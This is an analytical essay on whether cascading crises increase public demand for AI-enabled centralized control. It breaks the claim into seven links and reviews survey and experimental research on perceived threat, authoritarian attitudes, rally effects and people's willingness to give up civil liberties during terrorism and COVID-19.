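# How cascading crises could increase public demand for AI-enabled centralized control

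## The claim and its seven links

Cascading crises are crises in which one causes or worsens the next, as when a drought ruins a harvest, food prices jump, and angry crowds protest. One claim is that such crises make the public want centralized control, in which the executive has more power to monitor, decide and enforce, and parliament, courts, regions and the press check it less. The AI version of the claim is that after repeated shocks people will accept, and some will ask for, a government that monitors everyone through software, leaves many of its decisions to software, and answers less to anyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a world in which the destruction of a few great cities would probably win wide support for monitoring everyone.

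The claim has seven links, which concern psychology, voting, technology and law. A person can easily believe some of them and doubt the rest.

1. Crises raise perceived threat, which is how much danger people believe they or their society face, whatever the real danger. Higher perceived threat then raises support for strong authority. Some of that rise may be a change in authoritarian attitudes, a preference for obedience, conformity and strong leaders over individual freedom and diversity, which researchers measure by survey. Some may be only a rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for those in power after a sudden shock.
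2. People under threat accept real losses of liberty, such as a ban on meetings or police searches without a warrant.
3. The shift reaches elections and regimes. Voters act on it, and in some countries the result is democratic erosion: a substantial decline in a democracy's institutions, short of or leading to its collapse.
4. Cascading crises push all this further than separate crises do.
5. The demand attaches to AI surveillance and automated government. AI surveillance is monitoring in which software, not people, identifies, tracks or flags individuals in large volumes of data. In automated government, software makes public decisions or in practice settles them, as when a program stops a benefit payment and an official signs the letter without looking.
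6. Governments turn the demand into lasting powers. The ratchet effect is the tendency of state power to grow in a crisis and not return to its earlier level, like a wartime tax that survives the peace.
7. Safeguards fail to stop or reverse this. They include courts, parliaments, elections and the press, along with legal devices such as the sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

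### Cascades, demand and emergencies

Crises often arrive together without one causing another. In a cascade, one leads to the next, as when a burst pipe shorts a house's wiring and the heating fails. If the family's car breaks down the same week, that is a separate problem, which fixing the pipe faster would not have prevented. *Cascading Disasters*, an entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, reproduces a stricter definition by the disaster researchers Pescaroli and Alexander, in which the later events are unexpected and "tend to be at least as serious as the original event". The looser definition suits politics better, since a fairly small second crisis can matter a great deal to voters if it convinces them that the government has lost control. Voters may also miss the causal connection, for example by blaming the baker when a distant war raises the price of bread.

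Public demand is support among ordinary people for a measure, from passive acceptance to active calls for it. Leaders can take the same measure without that support. For example, residents show public demand when they petition the council for street cameras after a run of burglaries. If the police chief instead persuades the council in a closed meeting and residents learn of the cameras from the local paper, the council has installed the same cameras without residents asking for them. Politicians tend to confuse the two cases. According to CORDIS, the European Union's portal for research results, European decision makers assume that citizens automatically consent to security measures that involve surveillance, when the measures may not match what citizens think. Leaders can also influence public demand. A president who describes a border dispute every night as a fight for national survival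 may make the public feel more threatened and then cite that fear as the reason to act. Opinion polls that start after the speeches will measure the demand but can't show whether the speeches caused it.

Centralized control concerns who decides and who can object, not how strict the decision is. During an epidemic, a town council might close the restaurants after a public meeting, and a restaurant owner could challenge the order in court. Alternatively, a minister might close every restaurant in the country by decree, with the courts refusing to hear complaints and the ministry's AI software fining any owner whose card machine shows a sale. Diners stay home in both cases, but the minister's order is the centralized one, and AI does more to make it easier to enforce.

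Such control usually takes the legal form of a state of emergency, at least at first. A state of emergency temporarily gives the executive extra powers and suspends some rights. After a severe flood, a government may declare one, order people out of their houses, impose a night curfew and send soldiers to patrol the streets. Such declarations are a routine part of law, and about 90 percent of constitutions provide for them. The book chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* uses the term "emergency constitution" for the parts of a constitution that specify who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, who must approve the declaration, and who then holds which special powers. These powers commonly let the executive restrict movement, assembly and strikes, censor the press, and use the military at home. The chapter points out the paradox that these provisions suspend the constitutional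 order temporarily with the stated purpose of restoring it. Its definition leaves out emergency powers in ordinary statutes, which matters because a government can often act under a public health or disaster law without using the constitution's emergency provisions.

### Tolerating, supporting and calling for

"The public wants it" can mean that people tolerate a measure, support it or demand it. If a government puts identity checks in railway stations after a bombing, a commuter who is briefly annoyed at having to show a card tolerates the checks. Another who thinks they are a good idea and would be sorry to see them go supports them. A third who wrote to a member of parliament asking for checks before the government proposed any, and who would change their vote over the issue, demands them.

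Polls blur the difference between accepting a measure and demanding it. A respondent who says that station checks are "acceptable" may support them, merely tolerate them, or never have thought about them before the interviewer asked. A high acceptance figure is therefore poor evidence of public demand, and treating it as such is probably the easiest mistake to make on this subject.

The links also differ in how much public demand they need. In link 3, the shift has to be strong enough to change votes. Link 6 may need much less, because a government that already wants new powers can act as long as the public doesn't resist. Tolerance therefore matters more than it seems to. It also makes the claim harder to pin down, because a version that requires only tolerance is far easier to satisfy than one that requires the public to ask for surveillance.

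### Why the chain is weaker than its links

Suppose each link held with probability 0.8, and suppose that whether one link holds has no bearing on whether the others do. The probability that all seven hold is then 0.8 multiplied by itself seven times:

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

A claim can be doubtful as a whole even if each of its seven links is likely. According to the conjunction rule, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman state in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), two things together can never be more probable than either one alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each happens. Their earlier article, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), gives the example of a bag in which 90 percent of the marbles are red. If each marble is put back after it is drawn, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is only 0.48, slightly worse than a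 coin toss. People tend to guess too high because they start from 90 percent and adjust too little. A story that runs from a failed harvest to a surveillance state can lead readers to the same error, because each step sounds likely when it comes.

Size shrinks along a chain as well as probability. Take 100 voters and some invented numbers. A crisis frightens 60 of them, 20 of the 60 come to want a stronger leader, and 8 of those 20 change their vote. Every link here is true, and 92 people vote as they would have anyway. (Eight votes in a hundred can of course decide an election.)

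The figure of 0.21 assumes that the links are independent, which is a poor assumption here. If each link holds with probability 0.8 and nothing more is known, the probability that all seven hold could be as high as 0.8, if they always hold or fail together, or as low as zero, if at least one fails in every case. Where it falls in that range depends on whether common causes affect several links at once.

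Low trust in public institutions is the obvious candidate. Someone who thinks parliament is useless and the courts are corrupt has less reason to mind when a strong leader pushes past both, which would help links 1, 3 and 7 together. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose half of all countries have low trust, and every link holds with probability 0.95 in those countries and 0.65 in the rest. Each link still holds with probability 0.8 on average. But all seven hold about 70 percent of the time in the low-trust countries and 5 percent of the time in the others, for an average of 37 percent. That is nearly twice the 21 percent we would get if each link held independently with probability 0.8.

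Low trust may also weaken link 5 while it strengthens others, because people accept surveillance more readily when they consider its operators trustworthy, according to *A roadmap for developing acceptable surveillance based security measures*. If we swap link 5's two numbers in the same example, so that it holds with probability 0.65 where trust is low and 0.95 elsewhere, the total falls to about 0.27. These numbers are invented, not forecasts, but they show that the total depends on how the links vary together as well as on how strong each one is.

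Multiplying probabilities can also produce an estimate that is too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at best even odds at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chances at 75 percent, while Silver's method implied 25 percent. Trump won the nomination. Silver had probably estimated the later stages as if Trump would still be the weak candidate of summer 2015. Each stage's probability has to assume that all the earlier stages have already happened.

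This matters for all seven links, but most for the last. The probability for link 7 is the chance that safeguards fail in a country where frightened voters have already chosen a strong leader and that leader has already prolonged emergency powers. Courts in such a country are probably weak, and safeguards are more likely to fail there than in an average democracy.

Arbital's entry has two further warnings. The first is that anyone can drive a probability towards zero by listing more stages. If link 6 were split into passing a law and renewing it, with a probability of 0.8 for each, the product would drop from 0.21 to 0.17 even though nothing in the world had changed. The second is that the listed route may not be the only one. Lasting AI-enabled control could also arrive through a coup, through years of small conveniences without a crisis, or through a government that simply buys the systems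 and switches them on. Even link 4 isn't necessary, since a single terrible shock might have the same effect as a cascade. The product of the seven links is therefore the probability of only one path to centralized control, through cascading crises and public demand.

### What would count against each link

Each link describes a tendency, so one country that behaves differently does not refute it. Testing a link requires a pattern across countries, and that pattern must bear on the link's specific claim.

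Link 1 would be doubtful if surveys that follow the same people through a crisis found that perceived threat rose but authoritarian attitudes did not, or that those attitudes rose but returned to normal within a few months. A one-time survey in which frightened people hold more authoritarian attitudes does little to support the link, because people with such attitudes may be quicker to see danger.

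The strongest evidence against link 2 would be people agreeing that safety comes before freedom, then refusing a specific loss of freedom when it affects them. If people accepted the loss only for an unpopular minority, the link would be narrower but would still hold. Link 3 fails if people's attitudes change but their behavior doesn't. It would also fail if voters after a crisis vote out whoever is in office, including strongmen, and if crises lead to democratic reform about as often as to democratic erosion.

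Link 4 is the hardest to test. Two linked crises usually do more harm than one, so a stronger political reaction to a cascade might only reflect the greater harm. A fair test would compare cascades with separate crises of about the same total severity. The link would look weak if cascades drew no stronger reaction, or if the reaction faded with each new crisis because people were tired of being afraid or had stopped believing a government that kept failing them.

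Link 5 would be weaker if frightened people wanted firm action from human beings but were no more supportive of AI surveillance or automated government than calm people. It would be weaker still if support dropped as soon as a question mentioned software.

Link 6 can fail in two ways. Emergency powers may end, either on schedule or because leaders give them up early. Or they may last, but just as often where the public opposed them as where it wanted them. The ratchet effect would then be real, but public demand would have little to do with it.

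Link 7 fails wherever a safeguard works. This happens when a court strikes down a decree and the government obeys, when a legislature lets emergency powers expire under a sunset clause, or when voters remove a government that overreached and its successor repeals the powers. Late reversals also count, though a power can do ten years of damage before a court ends it.

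## Perceived threat and support for strong authority

The first link has two halves: crises make people feel threatened, and threatened people turn towards strong authority. The first half is easy to show. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the share of British survey respondents who named terrorism or a closely related worry as the country's most important issue jumped from 12 to 33 percent, as Stevens and Banducci (2022) report in *What Are You Afraid of?*

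Political psychologists have argued for decades about how threat affects support for strong authority, and mostly about whose views change. If a bombing persuades people who were not inclined toward strong rule, it can create demand for it in a country that had little, but if it only stirs up people who already favored strong rule, total demand may hardly change, though those people may become much more vocal.

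### Four questions about children

Researchers distinguish an authoritarian predisposition, a lasting leaning towards obedience and sameness, from the attitudes a person expresses at a given moment. They usually measure the predisposition by asking which quality a child should have in each of four pairs: independence or respect for elders, self-reliance or obedience, curiosity or good manners, and being considerate or being well behaved. Someone who picks the second quality in every pair gets the highest score, and someone who picks the first in every pair gets the lowest. Researchers call people at the two ends "authoritarians" and "libertarians", but many people mix their answers, so "high scorers" and "low scorers" are less misleading names.

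These questions are useful for studying politics because they mention no leader, party or policy. A researcher can test whether the scores predict support for tighter borders, for example, without the scores themselves being based on a question about borders. The answers are also fairly stable. The British Election Study put the questions to its panel three times in about a year, and the scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.76 from one round to another, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place in the ranking.

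Scores on an older measure, psychologist Bob Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism scale, shift strongly when experimenters change people's situation, according to a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that Schnelle, Baier and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition*. The scale probably measures current attitudes more than a fixed trait. A bombing can therefore raise a person's score on it without changing their answers about children.

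### Three accounts of who moves

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner proposed in 1997 that threat activates an existing authoritarian predisposition, an idea Stenner developed in a 2005 book. In their account, people who score high on this predisposition want above all for society to hold together. They become alarmed when leaders seem untrustworthy or people visibly disagree about basic values, which Stenner calls normative threat. They then back restrictive policies and intolerant views that they had kept quiet about. Low scorers like variety, so the same events leave them unmoved or make them more tolerant, which widens the gap between the two groups.

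Marc Hetherington and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argue that high scorers always expect danger, so an attack does little to change their views. Low scorers feel safe in quiet times, but when frightened they adopt the views that high scorers already held, which narrows the gap between the two groups. In *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, Hetherington and Suhay (2011) used two national surveys and found that high scorers did not become more hawkish under threat. Hetherington and Weiler (2012) address the same disagreement in their chapter *Threat and Authoritarianism: Polarization or Convergence*.

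Several later studies also found that low scorers shifted toward supporting strong authority under threat. Schnelle and colleagues describe one explanation, that a threat makes low scorers feel they have lost control over their own lives, so they accept outside control as a substitute. Similarly, a man who has always insisted on managing his own money may let someone else manage it after a thief empties his account.

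Stevens and Banducci think both camps are right because they studied different dangers. In their account, physical threat moves low scorers and normative threat moves high scorers. An attack is always a physical threat and sometimes a normative one too. After September 11, Republicans and Democrats sang together on the steps of the Capitol and trust in government rose, so high scorers had no reason to think that the country was becoming divided. In 2017, Britain was attacked during an election campaign. The opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, linked the attacks to British foreign policy and cuts in police funding, and newspapers criticized him for past contacts with the Irish Republican Army, so high scorers saw division as well as physical danger.

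The three accounts come mainly from research on terrorism and political conflict, so applying them to an epidemic or a financial crash requires some inference.

| Account | After a bombing | In an epidemic | After a financial crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Stenner | High scorers move if the attack exposes weak or divided leaders | High scorers move if people quarrel over how to behave | High scorers move if the crash discredits the main parties |
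| Hetherington and Suhay | Low scorers move | Low scorers move, since the danger is physical | Little change unless people fear for their own safety |
| Stevens and Banducci | Low scorers move, and high scorers too if leaders quarrel | The same as after a bombing | Mostly high scorers, if trust in leaders collapses |

### The Manchester bombing as a test

The Manchester attack happened while the British Election Study was interviewing a different random group of about a thousand people each day. Of the 34,464 interviews, 48 percent came after the bombing, so Stevens and Banducci could compare people interviewed before it with similar people interviewed after. For the main test, they used about 4,000 people who had also answered the questions about children. The researchers scored seven political preferences from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most conservative answer.

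Worry about terrorism rose most among high scorers, but their political views varied less with perceived threat than those of low scorers. Low scorers who perceived little terrorist threat averaged 0.22 on putting immigration control ahead of access to the European Union's single market, and those who perceived a lot averaged 0.40. For high scorers, the figures were 0.53 and 0.63. On whether Britain should keep its nuclear submarines, the average for low scorers was 0.42 with little perceived threat and 0.51 with a lot, while the average for high scorers did not change.

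Normative threat had the opposite effect. Where it was high, high scorers placed themselves further right (0.58 instead of 0.49) and low scorers placed themselves further left (0.36 instead of 0.47). The way Stevens and Banducci measured normative threat may explain some of this. They used how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders on a left-right scale, and people far from both parties are likely to be far to one side. But they found the same pattern with other measures, such as dissatisfaction with British democracy, so the left-right measure can't be the whole explanation.

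The total effect of the bombing was small. Taking both kinds of threat together, Stevens and Banducci estimate that it made low scorers 1.6 percentage points more likely, and high scorers 0.5 points more likely, to name the Conservative Theresa May as the best prime minister. On a 100-point immigration scale, the shifts were 3.7 and 5.9 points. These are also ordinary policy preferences. Someone can want fewer immigrants and more submarines without wanting a leader whom parliament cannot restrain, so the test supports link 1 only indirectly.

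### How far people move

The best estimate of the usual size of the shift comes from Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, a meta-analysis of 1,733 estimates from 326 studies conducted between 1985 and 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism had a correlation of 0.131 with conservative attitudes, 0.126 with hostility towards people whom respondents regard as outsiders, and 0.170 with scores for right-wing authoritarianism, the outcome closest to link 1.

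Based on the squared correlations, terrorism accounts for about 1.7 percent of the variation in conservatism and 2.9 percent of the variation in right-wing authoritarianism. Godefroidt also translates the averages into a survey scale on which people rate groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who felt neutral about the Republican Party, at 50, would move to about 57.

Even these figures may be too high as estimates of what an attack does. The conservative shift averaged 0.157 in correlational studies, many of which measured fear and politics in the same people at a single sitting. It averaged 0.072, about half a percent of the variation, in studies that compared people before and after a real attack or showed them news of one. Correlational results also reflect the tendency of authoritarian people to see danger more quickly. Hostility to out-groups was about twice as strong in studies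 from the United States and Israel as elsewhere (0.164 and 0.160 against 0.084), while the conservative shift did not differ reliably between countries. Only seven of the 326 studies came from outside the West.

Two attacks near London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019, allow a cleaner measurement because both happened during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that compared their opinions with the parties' positions. In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez compared people who used the site in the few days before each attack with people who used it just after. Support for tougher security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations in 2017 and by 0.12 to 0.13 in 2019. If opinions follow a bell curve, the 2017 shift would move the average person from the 50th percentile to between the 56th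 and 58th. Opinions on redistribution, state intervention in the economy and environmental protection did not change.

### Threat in general or terrorism in particular

The London Bridge result suggests that people want protection from what frightened them but keep their other opinions. Experiments suggest the same. *Do Threatening Events Increase Support for Liberal or Conservative Viewpoints?*, an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, notes that most studies linking threat to conservatism had tested only terrorism. If terrorism is unusual, a general rule about threat based on those studies would be wrong for floods and recessions.

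*Does Threat Exposure Increase Conservatism?* reports four experiments, with a total of 3,872 participants, that varied the kind of threat and measured 26 outcomes earlier studies had used as signs of conservatism. These included right-wing authoritarianism, how participants described their own politics, and their views on particular policies. Only Islamist terrorism had a reliable effect, and it raised support only for conservative counterterrorism policies.

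Anger may explain why terrorism differs from other threats. In three experiments with 2,395 people, *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shift* (2025) found that anger accounted for most of terrorism's effect and that the shifts it produced were narrow. Someone reading about a drought may feel as worried as someone reading about a bombing, but may have no culprit to be angry with or punish.

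The main evidence on the other side is *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), in which the psychologist Lucian Conway analyzed World Values Survey responses from 84,677 people in 59 countries. Conway combined more than 20 questions about threats, including hunger, lack of medicine, neighborhood crime, voter intimidation, and worry about war or unemployment (Dolan, 2025, *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected*). Support for autocracy meant favoring rule by a strong leader, by the army or by experts without public input. People who reported more threat were more likely to support autocracy in every region, on the left as well as the right. The link was stronger on the right and in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

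This fits link 1 better than most of the terrorism research does, because it concerns support for autocracy itself and covers the everyday dangers that cascading crises would multiply. But all the answers come from one round of interviews, and Conway acknowledges that they can't show whether the fear or the attitude came first. Schnelle and colleagues cite experimental evidence that authoritarians overestimate threats to society, and that this overestimate then hardens their views. Some of the questions also cover voter intimidation and biased news coverage, which are faults of a political system as well as threats. A woman who has seen voters intimidated at her polling station may favor a strong leader because elections in her town are a sham, whether or not she feels afraid.

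The experiments and surveys do not strictly contradict each other. Experiments frighten people for a few minutes, while surveys capture the effects of years of crime and hunger, and prolonged hardship may increase support for strong authority even if a frightening news story does not. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people through years of hardship. Until they do, the experiments are the better evidence about cause, and they count against a general effect of sudden threats. Comparisons across countries have also produced conflicting results. Dolan (2020) reports in *International study fails to find consistent relationships between conservatism and threat sensitivity* that a different study of threat and political belief found few consistent relationships across dozens of countries.

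### Why COVID-19 was different

During an epidemic, authoritarians in several countries were no keener on strict measures than before, while people who scored low on authoritarianism supported them more. The theory should have held easily in this case, because the epidemic was deadly and frightening and governments ordered people to stay home.

*Authoritarianism, perceptions of security threats, and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stevens, Banducci and Horvath, 2023) compares two surveys in England that asked whether the same ten issues were security threats. The first was in June 2012 and the second in July 2020, after COVID-19 had killed roughly 40,000 people in England and Wales. People who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely than low scorers to see immigration, terrorism and weak borders as threats to the country, and less likely to see the economy or the environment that way. Concern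 about a pandemic rose sharply among everyone but apparently less among high scorers, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers grouped the pandemic with the economy, the environment and scarce resources, high scorers' concern clearly rose less.

Stevens and colleagues think people who score high on authoritarianism care most about threats to social norms and to their own group. A virus is not a rival group, and much of the British debate was about resources and inequality, such as hospital capacity and unequal death rates. High scorers therefore reacted to COVID-19 much as they react to climate change. Other researchers have proposed that supporters of right-wing politicians followed their leaders, since Donald Trump in the United States and, at first, Boris Johnson in Britain played down the danger. Stevens and colleagues think this can't explain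 the pattern in general, because authoritarians also resisted strict measures elsewhere. The two explanations are hard to separate in England, where a right-wing government was in office throughout the relevant period.

Early findings from other countries differ. Schnelle and colleagues cite a US study in which authoritarian people were more willing to endorse state control over the epidemic, and a Polish study in which authoritarian attitudes rose during the outbreak and extended to a wish for national cohesion and a rejection of people who broke traditional sexual norms. Winter, Riordan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat*, cite observational research in which submission to authority, one component of authoritarianism, varied with the threat from COVID-19. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Stevens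 and colleagues concede that authoritarians may have been alarmed in the first weeks and calmed down before the July survey.

This evidence suggests that in crises without a human enemy, such as a crop failure or a long power cut, the people most inclined to want a strong leader may be the least alarmed. Low scorers may support strict rules, but for reasons that have little to do with obedience. For example, a nurse who wants the pubs closed to protect her patients may still protest if the government closes the courts. High scorers might react quite differently if politicians blamed people for the crisis, such as migrants for an epidemic or foreign saboteurs for a power cut.

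### The rally effect

A rally effect can raise support for leaders without making anyone more authoritarian, and it can benefit a leader who does not want extra powers. The standard example is President George W. Bush, whose approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 percent just before September 11, 2001, to 90 percent about ten days after. By January 2003 it had fallen to about 60 percent.

That case has strongly influenced what researchers believe about rallies. Godefroidt found an average correlation of 0.090 between terrorism and rally attitudes such as trust in leaders and attachment to the nation. Studies that referred to September 11 averaged 0.224 and the rest 0.061. Israel, which has had many attacks, showed no rally (0.004). Godefroidt found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, only in the rally studies, so the true average may be lower.

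European evidence for the rally effect, in which terrorist attacks increase trust in government, is weaker than it once looked. Much of it comes from surveys that happened to be under way during an attack, as the European Social Survey was in France when gunmen attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* explains that one such case can't show what happens after other attacks. Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, analyzed many such cases together and concluded that much of the European support for the rally effect rested on outliers like *Charlie Hebdo*. Peri, Rees and Smith (2020), in *Terrorism, Political Opinions, and Election Outcomes*, also found little evidence across Europe that attacks systematically change trust in government.

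A rally in support for a leader seems to require politicians to stand together for at least a few weeks. Stevens and Banducci found that after the Manchester bombing, when the parties were blaming each other, respondents were less likely to prefer May as prime minister once the analysis accounted for perceived threat.

It is uncertain how fast rallies fade, because only 22 of the 326 studies in Godefroidt's collection followed attitudes over time. After both London Bridge attacks, people in England identified more strongly as English, and the increase was still there on election day, up to two weeks later, but the survey website stopped collecting data soon afterwards. Bush's approval rating took more than a year to come down after September 11, though that is a poor guide to ordinary attacks. Even a rally of a few months would give a government time to pass an emergency law.

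### Which threats move whom

The evidence that perceived threat increases support for strong authority is strongest for terrorism and other deliberate attacks, where the average shift in attitudes is real but small and mostly concerns the danger itself. Broader evidence links hardship to support for autocracy, but it is much less clear that hardship is the cause. The evidence is weakest for natural disasters and epidemics, especially among people who score high on authoritarianism.

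An attack followed by a public quarrel among leaders, as in Britain in 2017, is the combination most likely to move both low and high scorers on the scale, and the reaction to it is the hardest to calm. Stevens and Banducci suggest reminding low scorers how unlikely they are to die in an attack, and showing high scorers that leaders agree and that the authorities are coping. A government can give the first reassurance alone, but the second also depends on the opposition, which has a strong incentive during an election campaign to say that the government is failing.

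## Trading civil liberties for safety

Link 2 is the claim that frightened people not only want a stronger leader but also accept real losses of their own liberty, such as a government that tracks their phones. Much of the best evidence comes from *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), which draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the COVID-19 epidemic.

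### What people said they would give up

Most of the responses come from a survey of about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries, which ran from March 30, 2020, to January 2021. A longer survey in March and April 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea.

Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 10. One was that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" to protect the health of the whole society. Others concerned letting the government see their personal data, letting it control the media, and suspending democratic procedures to give the president or prime minister more power. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or higher as willing.

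Across all weeks of the survey, 75 percent of respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights, 61 percent would accept government control of the media, 57 percent would relax privacy protections, and 57 percent would suspend democratic procedures. Countries differed widely. In the first weeks, 83 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights, compared with about 61 percent of Americans and 42 percent of Japanese.

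We can't conclude from these figures that fear made people more willing to give up civil liberties, because worried people may differ from calm people in other ways. Alsan and colleagues therefore looked for changes in worry that were unrelated to a person's politics, and found them in two places.

The first was local deaths. If deaths jump one week in one Italian region but not in its neighbor, people in the first region have a new reason to worry, and the researchers can compare how answers change in the two regions. They did this across 197 regions, allowing for lockdowns, the strictness of national rules and earlier deaths. About 83,000 people answered more than once, and comparing each person's answers over time gave similar results.

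The second was an experiment inside the longer survey. A randomly chosen half of the respondents outside China saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals, an explanation of how fast infections multiply, and a description of how distancing slows them. The other half saw none of this material.

The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people willing to give up each freedom when worry about health rises by one standard deviation.

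| Freedom | Using local deaths | Using the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Own rights in general | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Privacy | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| Free press | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| Democratic procedures | 22.9 | 13.8 |

The two methods agree fairly well, although the 13.8 figure is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment did not change people's willingness to accept limits on movement, such as closed borders or arrests for leaving home.

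### How big the effect is

Alsan and colleagues also compared the experimental result with the gap between Chinese respondents and American respondents, who were less willing to sacrifice rights. A one standard deviation rise in worry about the epidemic increased willingness by 68 percent of that gap for rights in general and by 83 percent for privacy.

That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. The researchers left some questions about democracy out of the Chinese survey because the questions were too sensitive, and Chinese respondents may have been guarded in answering the others.

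One standard deviation is also a large increase in worry, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above 84 percent of it if worry follows a bell curve. The hospital screens raised worry by only 0.128 standard deviations, so they directly raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by about 2 percentage points (0.128 × 16). A one standard deviation rise in local deaths raised the same willingness by 0.8 points, and willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 1.9. The large figures are therefore extrapolated from small shifts in worry. A new and deadly epidemic may well raise worry by a full standard deviation, but neither method measured the effect of an increase that large.

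Fear may not explain all of the experimental effect either. The screens also described how public health measures work, so some people may have become more willing to give up civil liberties because they now thought the measures would succeed. The results based on local deaths help check this, since a rise in deaths does not come with an explanation of distancing.

The experiment and the simple comparison gave opposite results on support for a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. In the simple comparison, respondents who were more worried about the epidemic were less supportive of such a leader. But when the experiment's screens made people more worried, their support rose by 0.66 points on a four-point scale for each standard deviation of worry. Alsan and colleagues think the people who worried most about COVID-19 tended to be those who cared most about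 democratic procedures, which fits the English finding that people who score low on authoritarianism took the virus more seriously. The experimental result is evidence that fear of disease can raise support for unchecked leaders, which the experiments described in the last section gave only weak grounds to expect. Approval of democracy as a system did not fall, so some respondents apparently saw no conflict between democracy and a strong leader.

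### Whether they acted on it

People can tell an interviewer they would give up their privacy without having to do so. To test whether people would act on their answers, Alsan and colleagues asked whether they wanted a link to a contact-tracing app. About 47 percent of those who had not seen the hospital screens said yes. A one standard deviation rise in worry increased the share by 22 percentage points, although asking for a link is a smaller commitment than using the app for months.

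The researchers also gave a separate group choices with real consequences. They told the group that one member, picked at random, would decide whether $1,000 of research funds went to organizations such as Privacy International and Reporters Without Borders. Participants could also have the researchers advertise real petitions against vaccine mandates, curfews and lockdowns. Their choices closely matched their survey answers.

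The donations and petitions show that people who refuse to give up rights will act on that refusal, so the answers do reflect something real. But because these actions all defended liberties, they don't show whether people who accept restrictions would do anything to get them.

### Who was less willing

People in the bottom quarter of income were 14 percentage points less willing to give up rights than those in the top quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than those with one. In the United States, Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white respondents. Differences in worry about health do not explain these gaps.

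Alsan and colleagues prefer a political explanation. Wealthy people can influence a government through donations and lobbying, while people without money depend more on ordinary democratic rights, and Black Americans have had to fight for those rights. An economic explanation is also possible, since a cleaner who loses a day's pay in a lockdown gives up more than a lawyer who works from home. But Black respondents were also less willing to relax privacy protections, which costs little money, so lost wages can't be the full explanation.

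Living under a repressive government may have a similar effect. South Koreans from North Korea, or with close relatives from there, were much less willing to give up rights than other South Koreans. The evidence from Germany is mixed. People born in the former East Germany became less willing to give up rights over time than West Germans, but Alsan and colleagues also cite a study by Schmelz in which support for such measures fell less among people who had lived in East Germany.

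Greater fear narrowed the income and education gaps in willingness to give up rights but widened the gap between Black and white Americans. Health worries made people more willing, but people who feared for their household finances were, if anything, slightly less willing. If an epidemic turns into a recession, the recession may therefore reduce the willingness that the epidemic created.

### A warning from China and South Korea

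The longer survey of March and April 2020 included a second experiment, which tested how people react when they hear about the costs of strict measures. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 8,206 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. A random half saw charts suggesting that China and South Korea had contained the virus. They were told that, to do this, China had forced people into state quarantine and sent officials from house to house to take temperatures, and South Korea had given out detailed information about infected people. They also read warnings from groups such as Human Rights Watch that such policies could permanently erode civil liberties.

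Alsan and colleagues found that respondents who received the warning became more worried that governments would misuse the data. Their average willingness to sacrifice their own rights fell from 6.50 to 6.36 on a 0 to 10 scale. They also set a higher bar for tracking the phones of infected people, wanting it to prevent about 55 of every 100 deaths before they would support it, compared with 51 without the warning. Demand for the tracing app did not change.

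The warning changed people's views on rights in general and on privacy about as much as the hospital screens did in the first experiment, but in the opposite direction. Worry about health also made people more willing to accept a strong leader and controls on the press, while the warning had no measurable effect on those views. One reason may be that the warning described quarantines and data collection, which people did not connect with parliaments or elections. If so, a campaign about privacy will do little to protect public support for legislatures.

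### Trust after September 11

The classic study of this trade-off, Davis and Silver's *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), used a national survey of Americans taken in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But the effect depended on trust in government. People with little trust were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing than others, as they were again in 2020.

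In a Michigan State University press release, Davis noted that more than half of respondents feared a bioterrorist attack could affect them or their families, yet Americans were "holding fast to most civil liberties". Respondents with low trust in local police were among the least willing to give up civil liberties.

Trust also depends on who is in office. In the COVID-19 surveys, people whose own party governed were 4 points more willing to sacrifice rights. Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism* shows that Republicans had come to favor liberties over security by September 2002, and that they later did so more strongly under Barack Obama than under George W. Bush. But in 2020, with a Republican president, Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to give up rights.

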